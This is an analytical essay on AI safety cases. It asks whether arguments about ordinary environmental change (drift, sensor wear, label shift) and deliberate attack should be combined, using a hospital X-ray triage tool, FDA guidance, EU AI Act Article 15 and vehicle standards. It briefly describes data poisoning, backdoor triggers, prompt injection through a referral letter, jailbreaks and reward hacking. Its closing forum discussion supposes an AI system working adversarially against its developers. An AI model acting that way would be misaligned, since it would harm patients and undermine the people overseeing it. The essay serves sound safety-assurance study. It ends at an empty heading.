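# Ordinary environmental change and deliberate attack in AI safety cases

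## Safety cases, ordinary change and attack

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. The people responsible for the system write it so that someone else, often a regulator, can check their reasoning. The practice developed in British industry. As Stroud recounts in *Assurance Cases Past, Present and Future* (2026), the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 set employers a goal without prescribing how to reach it, so they had to show why their activities were safe. In 1988 a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people, and offshore operators must now submit a safety case that identifies the major accident hazards and shows that risks to people are as low as reasonably practicable. Most regulated sectors in the UK have since adopted the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) lists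 carmaking, healthcare and high-rise buildings among its users, and examines how it should be applied to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

An AI system can have a good safety case when it goes into service and still hurt someone a year later. Its surroundings may have changed without anyone intending harm, which is ordinary change. Or someone may have deliberately tried to make it fail or cause harm, which is an attack. Engineers disagree about whether one argument can deal with both.

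### The parts of a safety case

A hospital might use an AI tool to assign each chest X-ray to an urgent or routine queue, based on the scan and the referring doctor's note. The tool's safety case might be as follows.

The claim is that, in the adult emergency department, the tool sends fewer than one in a hundred urgent scans to the routine queue, and that a radiologist reads everything in the urgent queue within an hour. The evidence comes from a test and from staffing records. The hospital ran the tool on last year's scans, including 1,000 that senior radiologists had judged urgent, and it sent three of those to the routine queue. The staffing records show that radiologists can keep to the hour as long as the urgent queue stays below 200 scans a week. The argument connects the evidence to the claim: three in 1,000 is well under one in a hundred, next year's scans will look like last year's,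 and the queue normally holds about 145 scans a week. The assumptions are what the argument takes as given: the X-ray machines stay the same, the patients stay similar, nobody tampers with the images, and the referring doctors write honest notes.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) divides a safety case slightly differently, into argument, evidence, objectives and scope, and requires the objectives to be about outcomes. "We tested the tool with the best available methods" describes a process, and "the tool meets the standard" describes a product; neither is a claim that patients are safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence: test results and red-teaming (hired attackers probing the system); benchmark comparisons; expert judgement where test data run short; and evidence about how the model works inside.

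The international standard on assurance, which Stroud quotes, defines an argument as valid if the truth of its premises would guarantee the truth of its conclusion, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose the hospital buys new X-ray machines. The argument for the triage tool is still valid, but one of its premises is now false, so it is no longer sound, even though nobody has changed the tool or the document. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, include the assumption that the future will resemble the past among premises of this kind. Stroud gives the more everyday example of two annual test certificates for the same car. The car passed in April 2025 and again in April 2026, but the second time it had a nail in one tyre and a cracked lamp. The tyre would have been in the same state if someone had driven the nail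 in on purpose.

### Four kinds of ordinary change

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built or tested on and the data it receives in use. Drift is distribution shift that builds up gradually. For example, over a decade the average age of the hospital's patients may rise, and more of them may have pacemakers that show up on the scan.

Sensor degradation happens in the equipment that feeds the system. As an X-ray detector ages, its images get noisier, which makes image recognition less reliable. *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) cites work in which noise, fog and changes in brightness or contrast all significantly reduced performance.

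An upstream data change is made by a team other than the one running the AI system. For example, the team that runs the referral form might replace a ten-point pain scale with a five-point one, for good reasons, and not think to tell the people who run the triage tool. A pain score of 5, which used to mean moderate pain, would then mean the worst possible pain.

The user population can shift too. For example, a neighbouring hospital might close its lung clinic, and within a month the clinic's patients would be arriving at the emergency department.

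Even a small environmental change can make a system fail. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained two software agents in a simulation to reach a goal without touching lava. The agents succeeded, but they no longer avoided the lava after the researchers moved it slightly.

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change and which stay the same. Here x is what the system receives (the image and the note) and y is the right answer (urgent or routine). P(x) is the mix of inputs, P(y) is the mix of right answers, and P(y|x) is the probability that each answer is right for a given input.

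| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | In the hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(y\|x) | More scans come from portable machines |
| Label shift | P(y) | P(x\|y) | An epidemic makes more scans urgent |
| Concept shift | P(y\|x) | Possibly P(x) | A pain score of 5 takes on a new meaning |

Suppose the tool misses 0.1% of urgent scans from fixed machines and 2.1% of those from portable machines, which produce poorer images. If one urgent scan in ten comes from a portable machine, the overall miss rate is 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 2.1% = 0.3%, matching the three in 1,000 from the original test. If the hospital comes to use portable machines for six urgent scans in ten, the rate rises to 0.4 × 0.1% + 0.6 × 2.1% = 1.3%, and the claim is false. This is covariate shift, because the tool has got no worse at reading either kind of scan, but more of the scans are now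 of the kind it reads less accurately.

Label shift can break the same safety case while the miss rate stays at 0.3%. Suppose the tool also wrongly sends 5% of routine scans to the urgent queue. In a normal week of 1,000 scans, 100 of them urgent, the queue receives about 100 + 45 = 145. During an epidemic, 300 of the 1,000 scans are urgent, though urgent scans look the same as before, and the queue receives about 299 + 35 = 334. The radiologists can handle only 200, so the safety case's premise about staffing fails and patients wait.

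Concept shift is the worst of the three for anyone relying on old test data, because answers that used to be right are now wrong. Nobody can learn what a 5 means this year from last year's referral notes, however many there are.

The notation does not distinguish deliberate changes from accidental ones. A person who feeds the tool doctored scans also changes P(x), but can choose the inputs the tool handles worst, even if those inputs are rare in the operational profile (the probabilities of different inputs in real use).

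### Four kinds of attack

Manipulated inputs are the best-known kind of attack. An attacker alters what the system receives to get a chosen answer, often too slightly for a person to notice. In one example collected by Siva Kumar and colleagues, researchers added noise to an X-ray, and a classifier switched from "normal" to "abnormal". The alteration can also be physical. Another team designed glasses that defeat face recognition.

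An attacker can also act earlier, by poisoning the training data. In one experiment on a model that sets doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, researchers made 8% of the training data malicious, which changed the dose by about 75% for half the patients. A backdoor is a subtler form of tampering with training. Researchers built a classifier for American street signs that classified stop signs as speed limits only when a particular sticker was on the sign. Backdoors matter for safety cases because a backdoored model performs well on ordinary test data, including data that the buyer has held back for checking.

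Prompt injection came later, with language models that act on the text they read. An attacker hides a command in an email, a web page or, in the hospital, a referral letter, and the model follows it as if it came from the person in charge. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* (2025) uses prompt injection as its standard example of a security failure that causes a safety harm. The injection breaches security, and the unsafe action that follows injures somebody.

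Misuse differs from these because the system may work just as its makers intended, but for a user with harmful aims. One hypothetical case in *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* is near the border between misuse and manipulated input. An attacker sends specially built queries to an online photo service's image classifier to make it solve captchas, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated visitors, so that the attacker can open spam accounts.

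### Sorting failures by intent

Siva Kumar and colleagues, from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted a common vocabulary for engineers, lawyers and policymakers, and they divided failures mainly by intent. A failure is intentional if an active adversary causes it in pursuit of some goal, and unintentional if the system by itself produces a result that is formally correct but completely unsafe. They list eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. The scheme led Microsoft to require a threat model (a statement of who might attack, what they want, what they know and what they can do) for every machine-learning system its engineers build.

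According to their table, seven of the eleven attacks don't break the usual technical rules of access. Someone who sends a doctored X-ray, for example, uses the same channel and permissions as everybody else. In traditional computer security, a break-in often leaves evidence of unauthorized access, such as an account used without authority or a file opened by the wrong person. With most attacks on machine learning, the only difference from normal use may be the attacker's purpose, which log files don't record.

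The taxonomy fits the distinction between ordinary change and attack only loosely. Its unintentional failures include harmful side effects and reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated goal while missing the real one. Both can happen even when the environment does not change. "Distributional shifts" and "common corruption" are the entries closest to ordinary change.

The list also classifies damage oddly. Every attack on it compromises confidentiality, integrity or availability, the three classic concerns of computer security, while every unintentional failure compromises "safety of the system". Taken literally, this makes the poisoned warfarin model only an integrity problem, although giving a patient the wrong dose is probably a safety problem too.

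### The SEMA framework

Nine years earlier, Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet (2010), in *The SEMA referential framework*, had described the same confusion in critical infrastructure. They reviewed existing definitions of "safety" and "security", compared how three sectors used the terms (power grids, nuclear generation, and telecommunications and data networks), and found that the definitions overlapped and contradicted one another. Their framework sets out the differences along two axes, system versus environment and malicious versus accidental, which give it its name. Applied to the hospital, the axes give four boxes.

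| | Accidental | Malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to the system | A power surge destroys the tool's server | An intruder deletes the model |
| Harm to the environment | A worn detector leads the tool to delay an urgent patient | A doctored scan leads the tool to delay an urgent patient |

Li and Hankin (2015), in *A Model-based Approach to Interdependency between Safety and Security in ICS*, summarise safety as dealing with accidents that may damage the environment, and security as dealing with malicious attacks that may harm the system, the environment or both. Neither category covers an accident that harms only the system, such as a power surge.

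Others separate safety from security by direction alone. Bloomfield and Rushby, in a footnote, treat safety as what the system does to its environment and security as what the environment does to the system. This works well for most purposes, but it makes fog on a camera lens a security problem even though no one caused it deliberately. Drift is likewise a security problem if a team divides the work by direction, and a safety problem if it divides the work by malice. If a project's safety team uses the first division and its security team uses the second, drift may be left to neither.

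The same fault can also result from an accidental failure or an attack. *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026) analyzes a drone using a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the faults that could produce it. One of those faults, the loss of control messages, could have either cause, and an attacker is more likely to target the control channel than a rotor. In the proposed method, a safety expert goes through the tree by hand and marks the faults that an attacker could also cause.

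### Where intent is hard to read

Careless misuse is the mildest of the difficult cases. Suppose a tired doctor uses the triage tool on a child, though its safety case covers only adults. The doctor meant no harm, so by the definitions above this is ordinary change, and safety engineers have long accepted responsibility for misuse that they could reasonably have foreseen. However, *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper about the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, lists misuse under both. Its glossary, which is meant to distinguish the two, includes "foreseeable misuse" among the sources of safety risk and "misuse" among the sources of security risk.

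Pranks are harder to classify as ordinary change or attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues report an argument that people who worry about attackers altering stop signs should worry more about the wind blowing one down, because that is more realistic. A teenager might also steal the sign for a bedroom wall. A driverless car would meet the same bare post in either case, and the teenager acted deliberately but without thinking of the car. Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter, raises a similar doubt. The taxonomy classifies the case as poisoning, and the users who corrupted the bot needed only ordinary accounts. Some may have wanted to wreck it, and others may only have wanted to see what it would say.

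Some people game a system without wishing anyone harm, and their behaviour resembles both ordinary change and attack. Suppose a family doctor notices that the triage tool moves patients up the queue when the note contains the words "suspected collapsed lung", and starts to include them for anyone who seems to have waited too long. Colleagues hear of it, and after a few months the phrase is in half the notes. P(y|x) has changed, and a patient with a collapsed lung is waiting behind people with coughs. No one wants a patient to come to harm, which would make this ordinary change. But the doctor is deliberately making the tool give wrong answers and will find a new phrase if the hospital blocks the old one, just as an adaptive attacker studies the defences and changes method in response.

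For someone writing a safety case, whether people react to the tool probably matters more than whether they mean harm. Last year's figures can help estimate how often detectors wear out. They are much less useful for predicting how a person will react to the tool, and this is about as true of a kindly doctor as of a criminal.

### One case, two cases, or two linked cases

The question is how a safety case for an AI system should treat ordinary change and attack, given that both undermine it by making its premises false and some events fall between the two.

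One answer is to argue about ordinary change and attack separately. The hospital would write a safety case about wear, drift and honest mistakes, and a security case arguing in the same way that the tool adequately resists attack. Engineers who favour this point out that bad luck (Murphy's law) is different from a clever opponent (Satan's law). *Not All Anquan Is the Same* responds to the objection that the two subjects are too intertwined to separate by arguing that doctors still need to tell causes, symptoms and treatments apart, though these are intertwined too.

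Another answer is to write a single case organised around the harm, because a patient whose scan is in the wrong queue is equally badly off whatever the cause. *A Safety and Security Framework for Real-World Agentic Systems* uses "safety" in this broad sense, to mean preventing unacceptable outcomes "whether accidental or adversarial", and treats security as one of the things safety depends on.

The remaining answer is co-assurance, which keeps the safety and security arguments separate but manages the points where each affects the other. The hospital's safety case assumes that nobody tampers with the images. Under co-assurance, that assumption would also be a claim in the security case, with its own evidence and a named owner. If the security team stopped believing it, they would have to tell the people who wrote the safety case.

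## The argument for separate cases

The argument for separate cases starts from the fact that an attacker, unlike a worn X-ray detector, can think. Alexander, Hawkins and Kelly (2017) listed several ways this changes an assurance argument. An attacker is intelligent and uses feedback, and the uncertainty comes more from ignorance than from chance. Defenders also rely on general hardening, which protects a system against whole classes of attack.

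### Why an attacker changes the argument

Feedback helps even an unskilled attacker. The triage tool missed 0.3% of urgent scans in the hospital's test. Suppose an attacker gets a copy of the tool, makes 1,000 slightly different versions of one urgent scan, and tries them all before sending any to the hospital. If the tool has an independent 0.3% chance of missing each version, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.997^1000, or about 95%. The versions wouldn't be independent, because they all show the same chest, but a real attacker would also use each result to decide what to alter next. More attempts make a miss more likely, which is one reason to measure exposure to attack by the attacker's effort and exposure to ordinary environmental change by hours of use.

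Detector wear is largely a matter of chance, and the hospital can forecast it from its service records. By contrast, a faint pattern of noise that would make the tool miss a collapsed lung either exists or doesn't, and the hospital doesn't know which. Another year of ordinary scans is unlikely to resolve this, but a single published attack could show that such a pattern exists.

General hardening is a response to that ignorance. Suppose each X-ray machine signs its images cryptographically, and the tool rejects any image whose signature doesn't match. This blocks images altered on their way from the machine to the tool, even by a method nobody has thought of. The security case then needs evidence that the signing keys are secret, but not a list of possible alterations. An argument about accidental image faults would more likely go through the causes one at a time, such as dust, ageing and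 patient movement.

Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a much older problem. Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line and adds a checksum, a short number that anyone can compute from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs from hers, he knows noise has corrupted the message. A typical 32-bit checksum would miss only about one random corruption in four billion. But if Eve intercepts the message and rewrites it, she can compute a new checksum to match, and Bob will not notice. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which works like a checksum but requires a key that only she and Bob hold.

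A million test messages without an undetected error would be good evidence that the checksum catches noise, but no evidence that it would catch tampering by Eve. This is probably the best single argument for separate cases. The example is a weaker argument for separate defences, because a message authentication code also catches noise, so Bob wouldn't need the checksum.

Lin and colleagues use this contrast to define AI safety and AI security by intent. AI safety is a system's ability to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings. AI security is its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. They put distribution shift under safety. A system can have either property without the other. A driverless car may be safe in ordinary traffic and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical AI may be well protected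 against data theft and still harm patients through bias. They argue that a clear boundary would help funders and regulators match each risk with people who know how to deal with it. Their definition of "AI safety" is therefore narrower than that of the *International AI Safety Report*, a major expert review that counts malicious use as a safety risk.

### The FDA's two risk assessments

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, recommends this kind of division. Its non-binding guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (February 2026), advises manufacturers to conduct a safety risk assessment and "a separate, accompanying security risk assessment". A risk assessment is narrower than a safety case but would supply much of the evidence for one.

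The FDA's main reason is that, in its view, nobody can use historical data or modelling to quantify the likelihood of a security incident. Manufacturers manage safety risks under an international standard, ISO 14971, in which the risk of a harm depends on its likelihood and severity. For security risks, the FDA therefore tells manufacturers to rate exploitability, meaning how easily an attacker could use a weakness.

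These methods can give opposite answers about the same flaw. Suppose a hired tester breaks into the triage tool through its maintenance port after two weeks of work, and nobody has ever attacked a tool of this kind. Someone who counted past incidents would put the likelihood near zero. The FDA advises manufacturers to expect this kind of break-in to get easier over the device's life. Before a device goes on sale, the FDA says, the manufacturer should assume the worst about how exploitable a weakness is or justify a milder rating. If the weakness is already in the US government's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to use, the manufacturer should design it out.

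The threat model should be just as pessimistic. The FDA recommends assuming that an adversary controls the hospital's network and can alter, drop or replay the data passing through it. This assumption is sensible when planning for an opponent, but an engineer who used it to estimate how often a network fails by itself could hardly approve any networked device.

The amount of work can differ as well. The FDA asks for security documentation in proportion to a device's cybersecurity risk, which need not match its general software risk. A thermometer with no connections needs little documentation, but the same thermometer needs much more if it is on a network or in a control loop that patients depend on. The harms considered also differ, since a security assessment may include risks to a company's business or reputation, which the FDA doesn't consider when it judges whether a device is safe and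 effective.

The agency wants separate analyses of security and safety risks, but it uses both to judge the same device. It calls the processes "distinct but connected" and treats cybersecurity as part of device safety. It asks manufacturers to explain how they transfer security risks into the safety assessment, and to check that a control for one kind of risk doesn't create a risk of the other kind.

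### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act makes the division in law for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices or to select staff. Providers (the companies that put a system on the market) must produce technical documentation that demonstrates compliance. This serves a similar purpose to a safety case, though the Act doesn't require one by name.

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the official text of the rule on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, sets out the duties. Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Providers of systems that keep learning in use must also deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities to change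 a system's use, outputs or performance. The threats it lists include data poisoning and manipulated inputs ("adversarial examples").

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) matches these paragraphs to two areas of machine-learning research. Paragraph 4 corresponds to non-adversarial robustness, which means maintaining performance despite noise and distribution shift. Paragraph 5 corresponds mainly to adversarial robustness, though it also covers wider security problems such as model theft. A change in image quality from a hospital's new X-ray machine would therefore come under paragraph 4, and a doctored scan under paragraph 5.

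Paragraph 4 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to unintended causes, while paragraph 5 requires it only to be "resilient" to attack, so Nolte and colleagues read the robustness duty in paragraph 4 as the stricter one. They suggest the reason may be that providers mostly control errors and faults but do not control attackers. That explanation fits software bugs better than ordinary change, because no provider controls an epidemic or the closure of a neighbouring clinic. Paragraph 4 also requires organisational measures, such as staff procedures, while paragraph 5 mentions only technical solutions. The omission is odd because many attacks begin with someone opening a malicious email, although the organisations using a system must themselves take both kinds of measure.

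The split is also fairly recent. As Nolte and colleagues recount, the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines put resilience to attack under "technical robustness and safety", and a 2020 policy paper kept it with robustness. The European Commission moved it to cybersecurity only in its first draft of the AI Act. This doesn't fit the older EU Cybersecurity Act, which counts both accidental and deliberate causes as cyber threats. Nolte and colleagues say that the AI Act "artificially splits" this concept. The mismatch matters in practice because a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act can count as proof of compliance with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The certificate may rest partly on evidence about accidental failures, but the provider gets no credit for that evidence under paragraph 4.

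These duties do not apply yet. Under the original timetable, every rule in the Act would have applied by 2 August 2027. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones the high-risk requirements but does not change the wording of Article 15. The requirements will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed areas of use, such as education, employment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety legislation, such as medical devices.

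Systems already on the market by then must meet the requirements only if their designs change significantly afterwards, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could buy a triage tool in 2027 and leave its design alone while the clinic's patients, machines and referral forms all changed. Paragraph 4 would never apply to that tool, even though the paragraph deals partly with changes in the environment.

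The amending regulation also makes it easier to handle Article 15's cybersecurity and robustness requirements separately. A high-risk system that meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements. The robustness requirements have no equivalent shortcut there. A provider could therefore deal with cybersecurity under one law and robustness under another, with different specialists working on each.

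### Three standards for road vehicles

Carmakers divide the subject further. Their older safety standard, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It assumes the vehicle would be safe if everything worked as designed. This assumption is doubtful for a car that navigates with cameras and machine learning, since it can misread a scene even when no part is faulty.

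ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), usually called ISO 21448, covers hazards that arise because the design or its performance isn't good enough for the situation. It expressly excludes cybersecurity threats. SAE International's *Road Vehicles* (2021), or ISO/SAE 21434, sets requirements for managing cybersecurity risk in vehicle electronics, and a single camera can fall under all three standards.

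| What goes wrong | Example | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| A part of the system is faulty | The camera's chip fails | ISO 26262 |
| The system works as built but not well enough | Low sun hides a pedestrian from a healthy camera | ISO 21448 |
| Someone exploits a security weakness | An intruder feeds false pictures into the camera's data line | ISO/SAE 21434 |

Separate standards let each group of engineers use methods that suit its problem. A chip has a failure rate, and adding a second chip may be the remedy. Low sun would blind a second camera of the same type too, so engineers working to ISO 21448 look for the conditions that trigger a failure, then improve the function or restrict when it may operate. Neither approach offers much protection against an intruder.

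The car industry's experience also complicates the argument for exactly two cases. If cases should be separated because different causes need different methods, ordinary causes may need separating from one another too. In ISO (2022)'s table of causes and standards, shortcomings of AI algorithms come under ISO 21448, while the effects of weather and other surroundings come under ISO 21448, ISO 26262 and several narrower standards.

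### Causes that belong to neither case

The argument for separate evidence is strong, but the boundary between the two cases is harder to define, and the organisations that favour separation place it differently.

Lin and colleagues distinguish ordinary environmental change from deliberate attack by intent, as does Article 15. The FDA does not, and according to its guidance, cybersecurity failures "can occur either intentionally or unintentionally". A technician who leaves a default password on the triage tool hasn't attacked it, but the FDA would surely want the security assessment to cover the password. The agency also concludes that cybersecurity risks are hard to predict because failures can be intentional or unintentional. That doesn't follow, since engineers predict many unintentional failures quite well.

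The difficulty of estimating likelihood does not separate attacks from ordinary changes either. The hospital could not have used historical records to estimate a useful probability that another team would change the pain scale, though that was an ordinary change. Banks, however, have years of data on card fraud and can forecast a good part of it, even though every case is deliberate.

Dividing cases by intent also leaves gaps. Suppose a family doctor writes "suspected collapsed lung" in referral notes to move patients up the queue. Paragraph 5 of Article 15 covers unauthorised third parties, but the doctor is authorised to send referrals. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, especially those that come from a system's interaction with people. A court might stretch it to cover a deliberate trick, but a safety team working through a list of faults could easily miss one. Jailbreaks,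 in which a user words a request to get around a language model's safety rules, raise a similar problem. Nolte and colleagues place them closer to cybersecurity, but the person responsible is often a paying customer with a valid account.

The vehicle standards also have a gap. One example in ISO 21448 is a car that steers itself on the motorway while a camera checks that the driver is paying attention. If the driver's mind wanders and the camera fails to detect it, the standard applies, because engineers should foresee inattention as a form of misuse. If the driver instead sticks tape over the camera, the standard doesn't apply, because it excludes deliberate actions that clearly violate a system's intended use, which it calls "feature abuse". The cybersecurity standard probably doesn't help much either, because the driver hasn't broken into anything and doesn't want to crash. In both cases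 the car drifts out of its lane with nobody watching the road, but it's possible that neither engineering team has considered the one with the tape.

Lin and colleagues accept that it can be hard to decide whether a given misuse of AI is a safety failure or a security failure. They also accept that either kind of failure can lead to the other. An attack can cause an injury, and an attacker can exploit a predictable bias that began as a safety flaw. They recommend considering safety and security together throughout a system's life, while keeping the definitions and much of the research separate.

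A hospital that wanted separate cases could close some of these gaps with a rule, such as making the safety team responsible for any cause that the security team has not accepted in writing. The safety team would then be responsible for the family doctor's trick and would need to think about how people adapt to the tool, even though, under the argument for separation, that subject belongs to the security specialists.

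## The argument for a single case

With a single safety case, no one has to decide which team should handle the family doctor's trick. The case starts from the harm, an urgent patient left waiting, and has to cover everything that could cause it. STPA-Sec, a hazard analysis method, also starts from the losses to prevent. Some engineers build a single case by adding attackers to an ordinary safety case. Others assume from the start that an adversary, perhaps the AI system itself, is trying to defeat the safeguards.

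### Adding attackers to a safety case

Bloomfield, Netkachova and Stroud (2013), in *Security-Informed Safety*, took an outline safety case for a device such as an infusion pump, which feeds drugs into a patient's vein. For each claim, they asked what would have to change if attackers existed.

The top claim is that the device, once in use, delivers its service acceptably, which includes being safe. Safety engineers often leave the device's surroundings implicit at this level. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a threat model to the description of the environment, and state which protections outside the device the argument relies on. They also put two new claims beside safe service. One is that the device keeps information confidential, since stolen design details could help someone plan an attack. The other is that it doesn't help anyone attack the device or other systems.

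The original case then splits the top claim into one about the present and one about the future. To argue that a pump will stay acceptable, its engineers consider all the events it may face, such as component failures and changes in its environment, and claim that the pump or another system will detect each event and respond. The diagram describes these events as "benign", so this part of the original case covers ordinary change. With attackers added, the claim about detection and response becomes two claims, one for benign events and one for malicious ones, so even this single case has separate arguments about ordinary change and attack at a lower level.

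The claim about malicious events also goes out of date for different reasons. A pump's parts wear out with use, but its security controls weaken as attackers become more capable and technology improves, even if the pump is not used. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that this could greatly affect how long owners can plan to keep such equipment.

A claim further down the case is that the manufacturer has found and dealt with the device's vulnerabilities and hazards. The original case lists only weaknesses in the product, while the revised case also covers weaknesses in how people develop and maintain it and in the organisations responsible. The evidence for this claim may also be attacked. Safety standards already require manufacturers to justify their trust in software tools, but an attacker could make a tool insert malicious code or leave out what it finds. An engineer reading a test report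 therefore has to consider whether the tester was honest as well as competent.

Several claims keep their wording and need only more supporting detail, such as the claims that staff have configured the device correctly and that users are properly trained. The claim that the delivered device is equivalent to the one the evaluators examined also keeps its wording, but it matters much more if somebody might have altered the device during delivery.

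According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the hazards remain the same, while judgements about how likely they are to lead to an accident may change. An overdose is the same hazard whether a nurse mistypes the rate or an intruder alters it, but its likelihood can differ. Suppose the pump gives an overdose only if the rate is wrong and the alarm fails, and each happens in one infusion in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, a patient gets an overdose in one infusion in a million. But an intruder who controls the pump's software can change the rate and silence the alarm together. The failures are then no longer independent, so multiplying their probabilities gives the wrong answer.

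The statement that the hazards remain the same holds for physical harm to the patient, which is the main concern of a safety case, but it isn't quite right for other harms, even in this example. A pump that leaks its design, or gives an intruder a way into the hospital's network, creates a problem that the original case didn't have, and Bloomfield and colleagues themselves write of "new hazards" when they add confidentiality.

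Adding attackers to a safety case takes a lot of work. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that a significant portion of the case has to deal with security explicitly, and that the device's design may have to change. They also expect it to be hard to show that security risks are as low as reasonably practicable, the usual British test. When a safety case already exists, their risk assessment method limits the work by focusing on attacks with large consequences and on differences from the existing analysis.

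### Rewriting claims to cover accident and malice

The UK Ministry of Defence's SafSec project had already developed one method for both safety assurance and security accreditation, the official approval of a system's security. *Combining Security and Safety Principles in Practice* (Cockram and Lautieri, 2007) gives a detailed example in which aspects of security support the safety argument and safety techniques support the accreditation.

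A common method lets a team keep a single set of safeguards and count each one against every cause it addresses. Signatures on X-ray images, for instance, would guard against both tampering and errors from a faulty cable. Two separate cases would each have to describe the signatures, and a team that later removed the signatures to save time might update only one case.

Researchers at McMaster University in Canada went further and rewrote the claims. In 2018 they had built an assurance case for updating car software over the air, which treated safety and security as equals. It helped them find a vulnerability in an implementation of Uptane, a framework for securing such updates. They later began to doubt the approach, because a malicious act can bypass safeguards built against accidents. *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* (Bandur, Lawford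 and colleagues, 2023) sets out their newer method, which starts with a complete safety case and searches it for places where a malicious act would break the argument.

The example is a fast-food coffee cup, chosen because it has no software, so that readers don't mistake the method for one that deals only with hacking. The coffee is at 80 to 100 degrees Celsius, and the safety case concentrates on burns because it assumes that the cup contains no toxic material. That assumption may fail if somebody wants to poison people. The analysts mark this assumption and continue down the argument, level by level.

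The safety case makes three claims about storage before use: moisture, pressure and toxic substances can't harm the cups, the packages carry storage instructions, and someone checks the storage weekly. All of this relies on people doing the right thing, so Bandur and colleagues add that access to the store is restricted and monitored, that the packages resist tampering, and that the people with access have been vetted.

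They consider this a poor place to stop, because the safety and security claims would sit side by side in "localized silos", with some duplication and less chance that anyone would notice how the two interact. Looking again at the wording, they see that the safety claims are about cups while the security claim is about packages of cups. They rewrite every claim to be about packages, which reduces six claims to four. One of the four is that nothing in the storage area can harm the cups "by accident or malicious action". At least two people now carry out the weekly check, which looks for both damage and tampering, and nobody can alter the record afterwards.

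Bandur and colleagues don't think protection against accidents is enough to deal with malice. A good lid keeps the coffee in when someone knocks the cup over, but a person who wanted to scald a customer could damage it in a way the customer wouldn't see. The method is meant to find such problems by having its users ask, for each claim about the lid, what a malicious person could do to make it false.

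The method has had only a small trial. Bandur and colleagues say that it isn't a full security analysis, and they left for later work a comparison with the older approach, which treats safety and security as equals. Starting from the safety case also limits the method. An analyst who goes through the triage tool's case will find the stated assumption that nobody tampers with the images, but could easily miss an attack through the server that sends the tool its software updates, because the case never mentions a server.

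### Assuming an adversary throughout

Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, wrote in 2024 in *Buck's Shortform*, his thread of short posts, that all the risks AI companies want to reduce with safety cases are fundamentally adversarial. The adversary may be a person, such as a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon, or an AI system working against its developers. Adding attackers to a safety case makes most sense if the case is mainly about accidents, and Shlegeris argued that the important cases for AI are not.

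Shlegeris concluded that safety engineering is a poor model for AI. In his view, engineers who work on aircraft or nuclear reactors mostly struggle with the complexity of what they have built. An AI system can be fairly simple in outline, but its main component is hard to understand, and the difficulty comes from an opponent. He thought computer security was also a poor model because, although it is adversarial, it is still mostly about complexity. He knew of attempts to adapt safety cases to adversaries, including a review by Alexander and others, but considered them experimental.

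If Shlegeris is right, an argument about resisting adversaries would cover everything that a frontier developer wants to show, and a separate safety case would be unnecessary. He wasn't, however, proposing to merge two cases.

Adam Scholl replied that nobody yet knows how to prevent AI systems from becoming adversarial, but that this is a gap in people's skill and not an inherent property of the field. Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, traditionally aimed to close that gap. Shlegeris conceded that he had taken for granted that developers must analyse AI systems as adversaries, and that in theory someone could write a safety case without doing so. This concession covers only the AI, because even a model with perfectly good intentions would have a few users who wanted to hurt people.

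A participant, Orpheus16, asked why the presence of adversaries should rule out safety cases, since a company that must show its risks are acceptably low has a reason to do more safety research whether or not the risk comes from an opponent. Shlegeris answered that many high-stakes industries do demand such evidence but that, as he understood it, those that deal with adversaries don't, so advocates of safety cases couldn't cite standard practice in their support. Medical devices are at least a partial exception, since the FDA advises manufacturers to assess exploitability before a device goes on sale.

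Seth Herd suggested that the difficulty might be useful. Companies could easily write safety cases for the models of 2024, which would make the practice normal. When they later wanted to release a far more capable system, they could not make the case without real advances in alignment, so they would have to wait. Shlegeris doubted that they would wait, given competition between companies and perhaps between countries. Richard Ngo worried that if the law defines an adequate case as one that satisfies the regulator, politicians can pressure the regulator to be satisfied. This worry applies to a safety case of any structure.

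Nobody in the exchange disputed the description of what companies want safety cases for. It is probably fair for catastrophic risks, but it doesn't extend to most uses of AI. For example, an X-ray detector wears out through ordinary use, and a hospital needs an argument that covers that wear too.

### Distribution shift and misuse in frontier safety cases

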